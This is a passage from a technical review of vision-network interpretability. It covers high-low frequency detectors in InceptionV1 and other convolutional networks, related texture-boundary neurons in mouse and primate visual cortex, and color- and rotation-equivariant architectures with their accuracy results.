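Now turn the image a quarter turn counterclockwise, which moves the fine texture to the top. Every position in a row now has the same signal, and the weights in each row add up to zero, so the activation is zero. Turning the weights as well gives a detector for fine texture at the top, whose high-frequency weights are

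1, 2, 1

0, 0, 0

−1, −2, −1.

This detector gives 6.4 on the rotated image and zero on the original. Rotating the image by 90° therefore moves the activation from one detector to the other without changing its size, as equivariance requires. This works only because the high- and low-frequency signals keep their values when the texture rotates. If the high-frequency signal were weaker for horizontal stripes than for vertical ones, the two detectors would give different values even if their weights were exact rotations of each other.

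An even texture of any frequency gives zero, because the weights for each signal add up to zero. But with b at zero, the detector also responds to just one half of its pattern. Fine texture on the right beside a region that activates neither factor gives (1 + 2 + 1) × 0.9 = 3.6. Setting b to −4 would remove that response and leave 2.4 for the full pattern, but it would also remove the response to the full pattern at half strength, which adds up to only 3.2. A detector of this simple form therefore can't require both textures without missing faint boundaries.

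### Inputs that don't quite fit

Unit 181 of conv2d2 responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has the kind of spatial structure an oriented input would need. If unit 70 of mixed3a used this structure, its weights from unit 181 should form a positive stripe down the middle of the window, where the boundary falls. Instead, Schubert and colleagues found that the weights are positive on the fine-texture side and negative on the other, though perhaps slightly more positive overall. Unit 181 contributes like an ordinary fine-texture detector, possibly because it responds more strongly to high frequencies.

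The slight positive bias is consistent with a small contribution of the other kind. Schubert and colleagues describe unit 181 as one of several exceptions that the two factors don't fully capture. One could measure how much these exceptions matter by removing the oriented inputs and replotting the detectors' tuning curves.

Color is another exception: in InceptionV1, bright green and magenta slightly activate the HF-factor and some of the units that contribute to it, such as unit 123. This may be why the images generated for the detectors have only green and magenta on the textured side.

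The detectors are therefore probably not quite invariant to hue. Green and magenta are opposite each other on the color wheel, so a 180° hue shift swaps them and should make little difference. A 90° shift turns magenta into orange and green into a blue close to cyan, which might slightly weaken the response. Drawing the same boundary in several colors of equal brightness would show how large the effect is.

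### From frequency changes to object boundaries

In mixed3b, the next layer, high-low frequency detectors contribute mainly to boundary detectors. Schubert and colleagues ranked mixed3b's units by the overall size of their weights from all high-low frequency detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries. Others in the layer detect bumps, divots, and line-like or curve-like shapes, and there is at least one unit each for center-surrounds, patterns, and textures.

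Schubert and colleagues call boundary detection by far the main use, which seems a little strong for eight units out of twenty. The count would be more informative if compared with the share of boundary detectors in the whole layer. The count is also based on weights alone, and a large weight has little effect if the lower unit is rarely active. Setting the high-low frequency detectors' activations to zero and measuring how the boundary detectors respond to photographs would be a more direct test.

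Many of these later units treat both polarities alike. Unit 345 of mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, receives strong excitation from detectors for fine texture on the left and from detectors for fine texture on the right. Let x be the sum that a "right" detector computes before max(0, …). If a "left" detector has exactly the opposite weights, and both have a constant of zero, their activations add up to

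max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|.

In the worked example, x is 6.4 for the original image and −6.4 after a half turn, and the total is 6.4 in both cases. After a quarter turn, x and the total are both zero. Each high-low frequency detector repeats its response only after 360°, but the total repeats after 180°, like the response of a line detector, so sixteen evenly spaced directions would become eight orientations.

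Schubert and colleagues group the high-low frequency detectors by orientation, regardless of polarity, for four boundary detectors (units 345, 376, 368 and 151). The weights within each group look very similar. The match probably can't be perfect, because an odd number of evenly spaced detectors would include no exact opposites. A boundary detector could compensate by combining the two detectors on either side of the missing direction.

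Olah and colleagues call this kind of circuit "unioning over cases" and describe another example in later layers, where the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines them. The two dog-head pathways inhibit each other. Opposite high-low frequency detectors wouldn't need to inhibit each other, because x and −x can't both be positive at the same position.

Multiplying the weights from conv2d2 to unit 345 leaves out the max(0, …) step, so x and −x cancel. Unit 89 of conv2d2 therefore seems to have almost no effect on unit 345, even though it strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that excite unit 345. *Visualizing Weights* suggests instead measuring how unit 345 responds to small changes in unit 89 for particular images, or finding the largest such response that any image could produce.

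Some later units need the polarity. To distinguish a textured center on a smooth surround from the reverse, a center-surround unit would need detectors whose fine side faces inward at every position, much as the green-purple center-surround units need a particular hue to face inward. Unit 276 of mixed3b, a center-surround texture detector, has strong weights from high-low frequency detectors but also relies heavily on earlier center-surround and texture units. Schubert and colleagues don't say whether the unit depends on polarity.

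High-low frequency detectors can also provide evidence against a shape, when they respond to a change of texture where there should be no boundary. For example, they excite unit 314, which detects double boundaries, in places where its pattern has a boundary at a certain angle. Elsewhere, detectors inhibit the unit if their boundary would cut through a region that should be continuous.

Changes in texture are only one cue for object boundary detectors. Unit 345 also responds to edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines, and some of the strongest weights into object boundary detectors come from edge detectors. Unit 345 could therefore respond to a smooth red cup in front of a smooth gray wall, even though the texture doesn't change. The direction of the change matters little, whether the change is in color or in frequency.

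*Branch Specialization* reports that a disproportionate number of mixed3b's boundary detectors are in the layer's 5×5 branch, which has 96 of its 480 units. The branch also contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related units, and many of the branch's boundary detectors share inputs with them.

Layers after mixed3b continue to use the detectors' output to help detect boundaries and continuous regions, which in turn help detect more complex object shapes. These later layers may represent the frequency change less clearly. Konz and colleagues found that probes in ResNet-18 recognized high-low photographs best in the third of the network's four main stages and less accurately after that. They suggest that the later layers have combined the frequency change into concepts closer to the object categories.

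## High-low frequency units in other networks and in mouse visual cortex

*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) described AlexNet units similar to the high-low frequency detectors before the InceptionV1 article appeared in January 2021. These "blur-contrast boundary" units respond to sharp texture on one side and blur on the other. Other convolutional networks have similar units, and in 2026 a study of mice found brain cells with a related preference.

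### Blur-contrast boundaries in AlexNet

Entezari and Bair started from an experiment on monkeys. Some neurons in V4, an area midway along the macaque's pathway for recognizing shapes, respond more to slightly blurred shapes than to sharp ones. Experimenters can show an awake monkey only a limited number of images, so it is hard to find out what these neurons detect in natural scenes. Networks don't have this limit, so Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet the same shapes the monkeys had seen.

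The set has 51 simple gray shapes on a black background. Each appears at up to eight rotations, 45° apart, which makes 362 rotated shapes. Each rotated shape appears at seven levels of blur. The main analysis covers Conv2, AlexNet's second convolutional layer, which has 256 units that each depend on a region of the image at most 51 pixels wide.

They then ran 50,000 photographs through the network. Conv2 has a 27×27 grid of positions, so each unit processed 36.45 million image patches. For each unit, they collected the ten patches that produced the highest values and the ten that produced the lowest, measured before the max(0, …) step so that inhibition was visible.

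They used two tests for blur selectivity. Both required a unit's largest response to any shape to occur at an intermediate level of blur. In the lax test, the unit's average response to all 362 shapes at that level also had to exceed its averages for the sharp shapes and for the blurriest ones. In the strict test, that average had to exceed the unit's response to every sharp shape and every one of the blurriest shapes. Of the 256 units, 28 passed the lax test, and seven of those also passed the strict one.

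Most of the seven units prefer blur across their whole field. Only unit 41 is a blur-contrast boundary unit. The patches that produce its highest responses have a blurry or blank region at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and those that produce its lowest responses have the reverse. The unit would show this reversal if it subtracted the fineness of the texture on one side from that on the other. Brightness may also play a part, because the preferred patches tend to be lighter on the blurry side.

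Entezari and Bair suspected that the shapes had not revealed every unit of this kind, so they looked through the patches for all 256 units. They judged that 36 units (14%) were mainly blur-contrast boundary units and that another 16 (6%) had this as a secondary role.

Their explanation is that blurring a shape raises such a unit's response in one part of its field and lowers it in the other. Averaging over shapes makes this worse. Suppose a unit is perfectly balanced, so that turning a shape by 180° reverses the sign of the unit's response. If a sharp shape gives 0.6, the same shape turned by 180° gives −0.6. The 362 shapes include the half turn of every shape, so the unit's average response is zero at every level of blur. That average can't be higher for blurred shapes than for sharp ones, so the unit fails both tests. The boundary units that did pass must be somewhat unbalanced, for example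 by responding more to blurred shapes overall.

The shapes also lack color. Unit 203, which the tests missed, prefers small red targets at the lower left against a featureless whitish area at the upper right.

That unit also shows how broad the AlexNet category is. The count includes units that may respond to color or to a blank area as much as to blur, so it is hard to compare with the count for InceptionV1's mixed3a, which also has 256 units but only fifteen high-low frequency detectors. Entezari and Bair call their classification subjective and want a numerical criterion. They also give no tuning curves for direction. The four boundary units they describe in detail all prefer texture at the upper right or the lower left, which is far from the full range of directions.

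In deeper layers, they found more boundary units in Conv3 and a Conv5 unit that prefers a blurred region surrounded by sharp forms. Sharp objects surrounded by blur inhibit this unit. Boundary units with different orientations could produce it, much as color contrast units produce color center-surround units. They describe blur-contrast boundary units as textural counterparts of double-opponent color cells.

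They predicted that animals have similar neurons and suggested looking for them, particularly in V4, using test images that contain a boundary between sharp and blurred regions.

### Similar depths and similar circuits

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues found units matching InceptionV1's in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. These are single units, not combinations of units chosen to imitate InceptionV1's. Their directions differ a little between networks, but the units in each network together cover the full 360°.

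The AlexNet units are in the second convolutional layer, the same layer that Entezari and Bair searched. In all four networks, the detectors lie between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. This agreement is only approximate, because AlexNet has just eight main layers and moving up or down by one changes the depth by more than 10 percentage points. The size of the image region each unit depends on may matter more than depth. A Conv2 unit in AlexNet depends on up to 51 pixels of the image's width, and a mixed3a unit with a 3×3 window on 43. The region must be large enough to fit a patch of texture on each side of a boundary, and the layer below must already distinguish fine texture from coarse.

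The circuits also look similar across networks. Schubert and colleagues applied the same factorization of the weights to AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, a relative of InceptionV4. They chose to extract the two strongest factors from each network. Each time, one factor was for high frequencies and the other for low, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. The method did not require this split between fine and coarse textures.

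All of these networks learned from similar photographs of objects. As a partial check, Schubert and colleagues looked at an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. They found three candidate detectors, labeled down-up, left-right and up-down, but don't report the right-left detector that would complete a family of four. The candidates suggest that the pattern is useful for recognizing scenes as well as objects, but they aren't evidence of an equivariant family. Schubert and colleagues also expect that someone could construct an artificial set of images that wouldn't produce such detectors.

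### Vision transformers

All the networks in that comparison are convolutional. Many newer vision models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from different patches using self-attention. No one seems to have looked for high-low frequency detectors in transformers.

Existing studies measure how whole layers or models handle spatial frequency. *Beyond Compression* (2026) examines how the accessibility of different frequencies changes from layer to layer, and whether the changes are larger than the layers' lower dimensionality would predict. It also cites earlier work arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high frequencies increasingly with depth. If so, the early layers would be the natural place to look for high-low frequency detectors, because fine texture is still available there to compare with coarse.

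*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) tests how well large pretrained models detect faint striped patches and noise at different frequencies. Many of the models, like people, are less sensitive at low frequencies. Neither test can reveal a high-low frequency detector, because a layer could carry plenty of information about both high and low frequencies without any unit that compares the two sides of a boundary.

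### Texture boundaries in cats and macaques

Neuroscientists had studied neurons that respond to related boundaries long before anyone examined InceptionV1. They call a boundary first-order if its two sides differ in brightness, and second-order if they have the same average brightness but differ in contrast, texture or another property.

A single weighted sum can't detect a second-order boundary reliably. Suppose the left side of an image has fine stripes with values 1, −1, 1, −1, measured relative to medium gray, and the right side is plain gray with values 0, 0, 0, 0. Both sides average zero, so subtracting one average from the other gives zero. If a first stage replaces each value v with max(0, v), the left side becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and averages 0.5, while the right side stays at zero. A second stage that subtracts the right average from the left then gives 0.5.

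Neuroscientists call this the filter-rectify-filter model. According to *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images*, experimenters have found neurons consistent with it in the prestriate cortex of cats and monkeys, just beyond the primary visual cortex. These neurons respond to both boundaries between light and dark and boundaries between high and low contrast. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors fit the model closely. The texture units in conv2d2 filter the image, max(0, …) rectifies the result, and the weights into mixed3a compare the two sides.

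Entezari and Bair cite a finding in cats, by Mareschal and Baker, that particularly resembles the InceptionV1 circuit. The orientation of such a neuron's inputs may be unrelated to the orientation of the boundary it detects. Similarly, the stripes in a blur-contrast boundary unit's preferred patches can run in many directions, whatever the direction of the boundary.

The evidence from macaques is less settled. Entezari and Bair report that a major study by El-Shamayleh and Movshon concluded that V2, the second visual area, is probably not directly involved in encoding shapes defined by texture. But *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli* reports responses in V1 and V2 to the orientation of contours with no change in average brightness. The results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of boundary, or because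 a population of neurons can carry a signal too weak to see in most single cells.

It is also uncertain how much such neurons contribute to perception. DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, asked people to judge the orientation of a boundary between high and low contrast. All parts of the image had equal weight in their judgments, whereas the regions close to the boundary should have had the most if people relied on the known contrast-sensitive neurons.

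Much of this work concerns contrast rather than frequency. Strong stripes next to faint stripes of the same width form a contrast boundary, and a high-low frequency detector need not respond to it.

### A search without a hypothesis in mouse V1

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found frequency boundaries without setting out to test for them. They used an optimization procedure to search for changes to an image that leave a neuron's response high.

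On the first day, the researchers showed awake mice 5,100 grayscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. They recorded neurons in an upper part of V1, the primary visual cortex, with a microscope that detects the fluorescence of active cells. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image, correcting for eye movements, running and pupil size. On a later day, they showed the same neurons images they had designed using these networks.

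To measure the model's accuracy, they correlated its predictions with each neuron's average responses to 100 photographs not used in training, then divided the result by the highest correlation that the neuron's own variability would allow. The median over 33,714 neurons in 14 mice was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

For each neuron they studied further, they used the model to find the single most exciting image. They then made 20 varied images by adding different noise to it and adjusting the pixels to minimize

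(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ).

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of r*. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards differences between images. It uses the smallest distance between any two images because the average distance could be large even if the images formed a few clusters of near duplicates. The procedure extends one that Cadena and colleagues developed for units in artificial networks.

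Ding and colleagues first tried the method on simulated versions of the two classic types of V1 cell. A simple cell responds to stripes at one exact position, and its 20 images were nearly the same. A complex cell responds to stripes anywhere in its field, and the dark stripes fell in different places across its images. The method therefore recovers invariances that the researchers had built into the simulated cells.

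In 500 real neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, a little below the model's target of 85%. Two kinds of control image were closer to the most exciting image than any of the varied ones, but random alterations produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and similar patches of real photographs produced 63%. The varied images thus differ from the most exciting image in particular ways that the neuron tolerates.

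Mice have poor eyesight, so the varied images might have looked the same to them. Ding and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to use the recorded activity of the whole population to distinguish between two of a neuron's images. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Two-part receptive fields

For many neurons, the 20 images had what looked like different crops of a single texture in one part of the receptive field, and the same pattern in the same place in the other part. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

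They turned the description into a formula,

image = m_V · T + m_F · M,

where M is the most exciting image, T is a random crop from a texture optimized for the neuron, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts of the field. They showed images built this way to the mice. With texture over the whole field, the response was only 31% of that to the original varied images. With texture in the variable part alone, it was 86%.

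The response depends on both parts of the most exciting image and on what each part contains. Masking the fixed part reduced the response to 74%, and masking the variable part reduced it to 33%. Putting random patches of photographs in the fixed part reduced the response to 55%, and using another neuron's texture in the variable part reduced it to 74%.

Several other explanations failed. The result did not depend on the size of the eye movements, and electrode recordings gave values similar to those from the microscope. The two parts did not correspond to the center and surround of a classical receptive field.

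However, bipartite cells are not sharply distinct from other cell types. An index of how much of the receptive field tolerates shifted texture had a median of 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for V1 neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. Ding and colleagues report "many" bipartite neurons but give no count.

### Frequency and object boundaries

The comparison with high-low frequency detectors is based on further tests on 1,200 randomly selected neurons from six mice. About 77% of these neurons preferred a higher median frequency in the variable part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the opposite. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences after the same procedure, so the optimization itself doesn't explain the preference.

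In the tests with artificial gratings, the fine, high-frequency stripes repeated every 6° to 16° of the visual field and the coarse, low-frequency ones every 16° to 58°. A fist at arm's length covers about 10°, so texture that is fine for a mouse would look coarse to a person.

With patches of natural photographs, frequency had the expected effect, but only weakly. Finer content in the variable part went with a stronger response in 65% of neurons (median correlation 0.09), and finer content in the fixed part went with a weaker response in 79% (median −0.14). A correlation of −0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation, so other properties of the patches must matter far more.

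To study object boundaries, Ding and colleagues used 11,788 bird photographs in which people had marked the outline of each bird. In the crops that activated a neuron most, the variable part of its receptive field tended to lie on the bird and the fixed part on the background. Birds have finely patterned feathers and photographers often blur the background, so the neurons could be responding to objects or to differences in spatial frequency.

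They separated the two by keeping the outlines and filling the bird and the background with gratings of equal brightness and contrast. One quarter of the images had the same grating throughout. In the others, the two gratings differed in orientation, frequency, or both.

| Image that activated the neuron most | Share of images | Share of V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One grating throughout | 25% | 0.9% |
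| Different orientation only | 25% | 21.6% |
| Different frequency only | 25% | 39.2% |
| Different frequency and orientation | 25% | 38.3% |

In total, 77.5% of the neurons preferred an image with a difference in frequency, though only half the images had one. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred an image with a single grating. In these images, the variable part of the receptive field lined up with the finer grating, whether that grating filled the bird or the background. The neurons therefore seem to respond to frequency more than to the distinction between object and background. Ding and colleagues note that people use a similar cue, often seeing the region with the finer pattern as the object.

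The researchers ran all of these frequency and boundary tests in the model. In the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), a press release about the study, Alexander Ecker says that "the predicted best images are not fantasies of our AI model". The recordings support this for the synthesized images, but the researchers did not show the mice the grating boundaries. The model was trained on photographs, so its predictions could be less accurate for gratings with bird-shaped edges.

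### How closely the mouse cells match the artificial units

Ding and colleagues compare mouse visual cortex with artificial networks by citing Schubert and colleagues. They did not run their own procedure on an artificial network or show one the images they showed the mice. In the abstract of their April 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, they suggest that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems. They left this out of the published abstract, and in the published discussion they say only that the feature may be common to both.

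| Property | InceptionV1's detectors | Mouse V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Fine textures in general | Shifted crops of one preferred texture |
| Coarse side | Coarse or smooth textures in general | One pattern in a fixed place |
| How common | 15 of 256 units in mixed3a | About 77% of 1,200 neurons prefer finer content in the variable part |
| Color | Green and magenta slightly strengthen the fine-texture signal | Untested, since all images were gray |
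| Test of drawn frequency boundaries | On the units themselves | On a model of the neurons |
| Inputs | Fine- and coarse-texture units with little preference for direction | Unknown |

The mouse neurons and the high-low frequency detectors differ most on the coarse side. According to the preprint, images that let both parts of the field shift produced only 69% as much response in the model as images with one fixed part. A high-low frequency detector whose coarse side responds to any low-frequency texture should tolerate such shifts better. But Schubert and colleagues don't report shifting the pattern on one side of a mixed3a unit while holding the other side still, so this difference is partly a guess. If a coarse pattern repeats over a distance wider than its part of the field, only a gradual change from light to dark fits there, and a cell that responds to this gradient only in one place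 may look similar to one that responds to a smooth region. Generating 20 varied images for each high-low frequency detector, with the same rule as for the mice, would allow a direct comparison.

Another difference is that most neurons in mouse V1 have some preference for frequency boundaries, while in InceptionV1 a small group of units specializes in them, alongside separate units for lines, curves and colors. The preference may be one of several properties of an ordinary V1 neuron. If so, only the most strongly bipartite cells would be good counterparts to the artificial detectors.

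The wiring of the mouse cells could show whether they combine separate signals for fine and coarse texture. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs, with 19 neurons on the sending side, in MICrONS, a dataset that records both the activity of neurons in one mouse and the connections between them. Receiving neurons tolerated more variation in their images than sending neurons did, by 0.16 on an index that is about 0 for simple cells and 1 for complex cells. The difference was 0.14 for neurons that ran close together without connecting. These results fit the idea that V1 builds up invariance in steps, but they don't show what input each half of a bipartite field receives.

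No one seems to have shown that the mouse cells together cover all orientations. Ding and colleagues don't report a distribution of directions, but they have the data to calculate one. Their masks give the locations of the fixed and variable parts of each neuron's receptive field, and the line from the center of the fixed part to the center of the variable part gives the neuron's direction. If the directions of the 1,200 neurons were evenly spread, about 100 would fall in each 30° sector.

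Even full coverage would not make the cells rotated copies of one another. Unlike a convolutional unit, each mouse neuron covers only its own part of the visual field. The model can correct for this by moving all the receptive fields to the same place, as Ding and colleagues did for another purpose. One could then rotate an image and check whether a second neuron responds to it as strongly as the first did to the original. The responses probably would not match exactly, because each neuron has its own texture and fixed pattern, and a true copy would need rotated versions of both.

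## Networks built to share features across hue or rotation

InceptionV1 has to learn every member of a feature family separately, and the copies come out slightly uneven. Some other networks learn one detector, and their architecture derives the rest from it.

Convolution already shares features across positions. Olah and colleagues point out that a network without it relearns the same Gabor filters at different places in the image. In conv2d0, one shared filter replaces 12,544 separate copies, one for each position on a 112 × 112 grid. A convolutional network still learns separate copies for different orientations, scales and hues, but later architectures remove the need to learn some of those too.

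### Equal weights for equal relations

All these designs enforce a rule that holds only approximately in InceptionV1's hue circuit: W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)) for every transformation T. Two weights are therefore equal whenever the units they connect are related in the same way. With 16 rotated copies of a detector in each of two successive layers, only 16 of the 256 weights between them are free. Rotation also turns the positions in the window, so a weight at the right of the window for one pair of units reappears 22.5° further around for the next pair.

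If the lower unit a is invariant, T(a) = a, so the weights from a to the 16 higher units must be rotated versions of one another. This is roughly true for InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors.

Forcing a network to share features across hue or rotation prevents gaps, uneven spacing and odd members in a family of detectors, but it also produces redundant copies. Sixteen rotations of a round center-surround detector are 16 identical units, and 16 rotations of a line detector are eight pairs of duplicates. The network also can't give vertical edges more units than diagonal ones, even if that would be useful for its training images.

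### Sixteen forced rotations

Olah and colleagues trained a network of this kind on ImageNet to see whether it would learn the families they had found in InceptionV1. It was loosely based on InceptionV1, but half of its units came in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. They did not try to tune it and describe its accuracy as "abysmal", but in mixed3b they found counterparts of four InceptionV1 families: curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors (for sharp curves that stick out) and oriented fur detectors (for fur parting in a particular direction).

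Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. It could have failed, since the forced copying could have pushed the network toward quite different patterns, especially if the members of InceptionV1's families had differed in ways that mattered. Only the patterns count as evidence, because the design guarantees the rotated copies, and the people who matched the patterns already knew what they hoped to find. Olah and colleagues don't report how many features had no counterpart, or whether someone unfamiliar with InceptionV1 would have sorted them the same way. Because accuracy was low, it is also unclear whether a network with shared features could use them as well as InceptionV1 uses its own.

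The experiment offers only indirect support for the families covered here. InceptionV1's boundary detectors take input from high-low frequency detectors, but they also use edges and color, so a network could build them without any detector for changes in texture. The comparison covers mixed3b, but the high-low frequency detectors are in mixed3a. The article displays all of the network's features, so a reader could look for high-low frequency detectors among them.

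It also reports no hue family, and its design didn't require one. Color contrast units would be a partial exception. Rotating a green-purple unit by 180° gives the purple-green one, so the 16 forced rotations include the opposite hue. The network would still have to learn blue-yellow separately.

### Hue shift as a rotation

Lengyel and colleagues cite these findings from InceptionV1 as a reason to build hue sharing into a network, especially into its first layers. They treat a pixel's red, green and blue values as a point in space. Grays lie on the line where all three values are equal, and shifting the hue by an angle θ rotates the point about that line:

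new red = p·R + q·G + r·B

new green = r·R + p·G + q·B

new blue = q·R + r·G + p·B,

where p = (1 + 2 cos θ)/3, q = (1 − cos θ)/3 − sin θ/√3 and r = (1 − cos θ)/3 + sin θ/√3. The three numbers always add up to 1, which is why grays stay as they are.

At 120°, p and q are 0 and r is 1, so the matrix is

0, 0, 1

1, 0, 0

0, 1, 0.

The red value moves to the green channel, the green value to the blue channel, and the blue value to the red channel. Pure red (1, 0, 0) becomes pure green (0, 1, 0).

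The first layer rotates its filters instead of the image. Rotating a pixel and a filter together leaves their weighted sum unchanged, so rotating the pixel one way has the same effect as rotating the filter the other way. For example, a filter with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) responds to red, and its two rotated copies are (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1). A red pixel gives the three filters the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a green pixel gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which are the same values shifted by one place. Rotating a black-and-white filter doesn't change it, so the layer computes the same thing three times.

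Hidden layers have no red, green and blue values to rotate, so they instead reorder the weights cyclically among the three hue copies, as the weight-sharing rule requires. Preprocessing must also preserve the symmetry. Networks commonly rescale each color channel by its own average and spread, which would move the gray axis, so Lengyel and colleagues use one average and one spread for all three channels.

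### Accuracy and cost

Sharing features across hues helps most when some colors are rare in training. In one test, networks had to identify both a digit and its color (red, green or blue) after training on only 1,514 images, spread very unevenly over the 30 combinations. The color-equivariant network reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary one, because it could apply what it learned about a common red 4 to a rare blue 4.

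Lengyel and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, varying how many of the four stages share filters across three hues. After the last stage that shares filters, the network pools the three hue copies into one, so later layers are invariant to hue shifts of 120°. They narrowed the networks slightly to keep the number of weights about the same.

| Stages with hue sharing | Accuracy, original colors | Accuracy, average over hue shifts | Multiplications per image (billions) |
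|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.7% | 54.7% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 70.1% | 63.0% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 69.4% | 61.0% | 8.8 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 56.9% | 10.3 |

Sharing features across hue in one early stage gives most of the benefit with the least computation. This fits the finding that InceptionV1's hue families are concentrated in its early layers. However, networks with more shared stages are also narrower, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

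Training on randomly recolored photographs, known as color jitter, improves robustness more than the architecture does. It raises the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on hue-shifted ImageNet images from 54.7% to 67.1%, and combining it with two shared stages gives 68.7%. On shifted images from a dataset of 102 flower species, the ordinary network reaches 13.4%, the fully shared one 33.3%, and the ordinary one with jitter 68.4%. The shared network does well at shifts of exactly 120° in either direction but much worse in between, where it has no copies.

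Full hue symmetry may also be the wrong assumption for flowers. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Barberton daisy that looks like an Osteospermum, a different flower, when its color changes. The paper's network learns which hue shifts to keep for each image, starting with a bias toward keeping all of them. An ordinary network can also learn such exceptions, which is another reason not to expect its hue families to be perfectly even.

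### Colors outside the valid range

Color values in image files lie between 0 and 1 (after rescaling), so valid colors fill a cube. Rotating the cube about its gray diagonal maps it onto itself only at multiples of 120°. Any other angle moves some corners outside the cube. For example, a 60° rotation turns pure red, (1, 0, 0), into (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), which has a negative amount of blue. The nearest valid color is (0.67, 0.67, 0), and rotating that back by 60° gives (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), a paler red than the original.

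Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette measured this loss on whole images in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024). Rotating the hue by one step and back left an error above 7% for every number of steps they tried except one and three.

Their own design, presented at ICLR in 2025, shifts the hue of the input image instead of the filters. It converts the image to HSL, a color space with separate channels for hue, saturation and lightness, and adds a constant to the hue channel, wrapping back to zero after a full circle. The shift always produces valid colors and can be reversed. The network makes one shifted copy of the image per hue step and applies the same filters to every copy. Later layers share weights cyclically, as before.

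To compare the designs, Yang and colleagues computed

error = |f(g·x) − g·f(x)| ÷ |f(g·x) + g·f(x)|,

which is zero for perfect equivariance. With four hue steps, their error was over three orders of magnitude lower than that of the rotated filters.

That figure probably makes the older design look worse than it is. Yang and colleagues define g as a shift in HSL, which is the shift built into their own network. They attribute the problem to invalid values in the filters, but filter weights can be negative. Lengyel and colleagues trace the mismatch to the test images. When they rotated those images without moving the colors back into range, accuracy was equally high at every hue step built into the network. Rotated filters are thus equivariant to rotation in RGB (red, green and blue values) but only approximately equivariant to the hue shift in ordinary image software.

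The gain in accuracy is much smaller than the gain in equivariance. Yang and colleagues trained networks on drawings of solid shapes in warm colors and tested them in cold ones. An ordinary network misclassified 51% of the images, a network using rotated filters with four steps misclassified 0.6%, and the new design misclassified none. With three steps, both designs just exchange the color channels, and they did equally well. On ImageNet, the new design with three steps had an error of 30.3%, compared with 30.7% for both rotated filters and an ordinary ResNet-18. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Lengyel and colleagues trained also had an error of 30.3%, so differences this small mean little. With four steps, the new design lowered the error on photographs of cars from 25.4% to 20.4% but raised it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, from 32.0% to 34.7%.

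Adding hue steps increases computation because each layer evaluates every copy of every filter. If the number of weights is fixed, adding steps also reduces the number of different filters the network can have. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the lowest error on recolored digits, 2.0%, with four hue steps. With 20 steps, the last layer had shrunk from 20 channels to 6, and the error was 9.2%.

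The same work extends exact equivariance to saturation, which is harder because saturation stops at gray and at fully vivid. The earlier design added a constant and cut off anything above the maximum, and its average equivariance error was 0.445. The new one places saturation on a circle,

saturation = ½ + ½ sin φ,

and shifts φ. Four steps of 90° take a half-saturated color to fully vivid, back to half, to gray, and back to half again. The average error drops to about 0.000005, but the transformation has changed as well. One step makes a half-saturated color more vivid and a fully vivid one less so, which isn't what people usually mean by raising an image's saturation.

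Sharing features across the property that varies in the data can matter more than making the sharing exact. On tissue images from different hospitals, which differ unevenly in saturation, sharing across four hues lowered the error only from 28.9% to 27.5%, while sharing across four saturation levels lowered it to 12.1%.

### What counts as a hue-shifted copy

The difference between the two designs also affects how to measure families in an ordinary network. Suppose a first-layer unit has color weights (1, −0.2, −0.2), so pure red gives it a value of 1, and a second unit is an exact copy rotated by 60° in RGB, with weights (0.6, 0.6, −0.6). To check the match, one shifts the red image by 60° and sees whether the second unit also gives 1.

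| How the image shifts by 60° | Pure red becomes | Second unit gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in RGB, invalid values kept | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) | 1.0 |
| Rotation in RGB, moved into range | (0.67, 0.67, 0) | 0.8 |
| Hue shift in HSL | (1, 1, 0) | 1.2 |

Depending on the definition, the same two units are perfect copies, 20% too weak or 20% too strong. Hue angles in the two color spaces never differ by much more than 1°. The main difference is in brightness, because rotation keeps the sum of the three values at 1, while the HSL shift doubles it.

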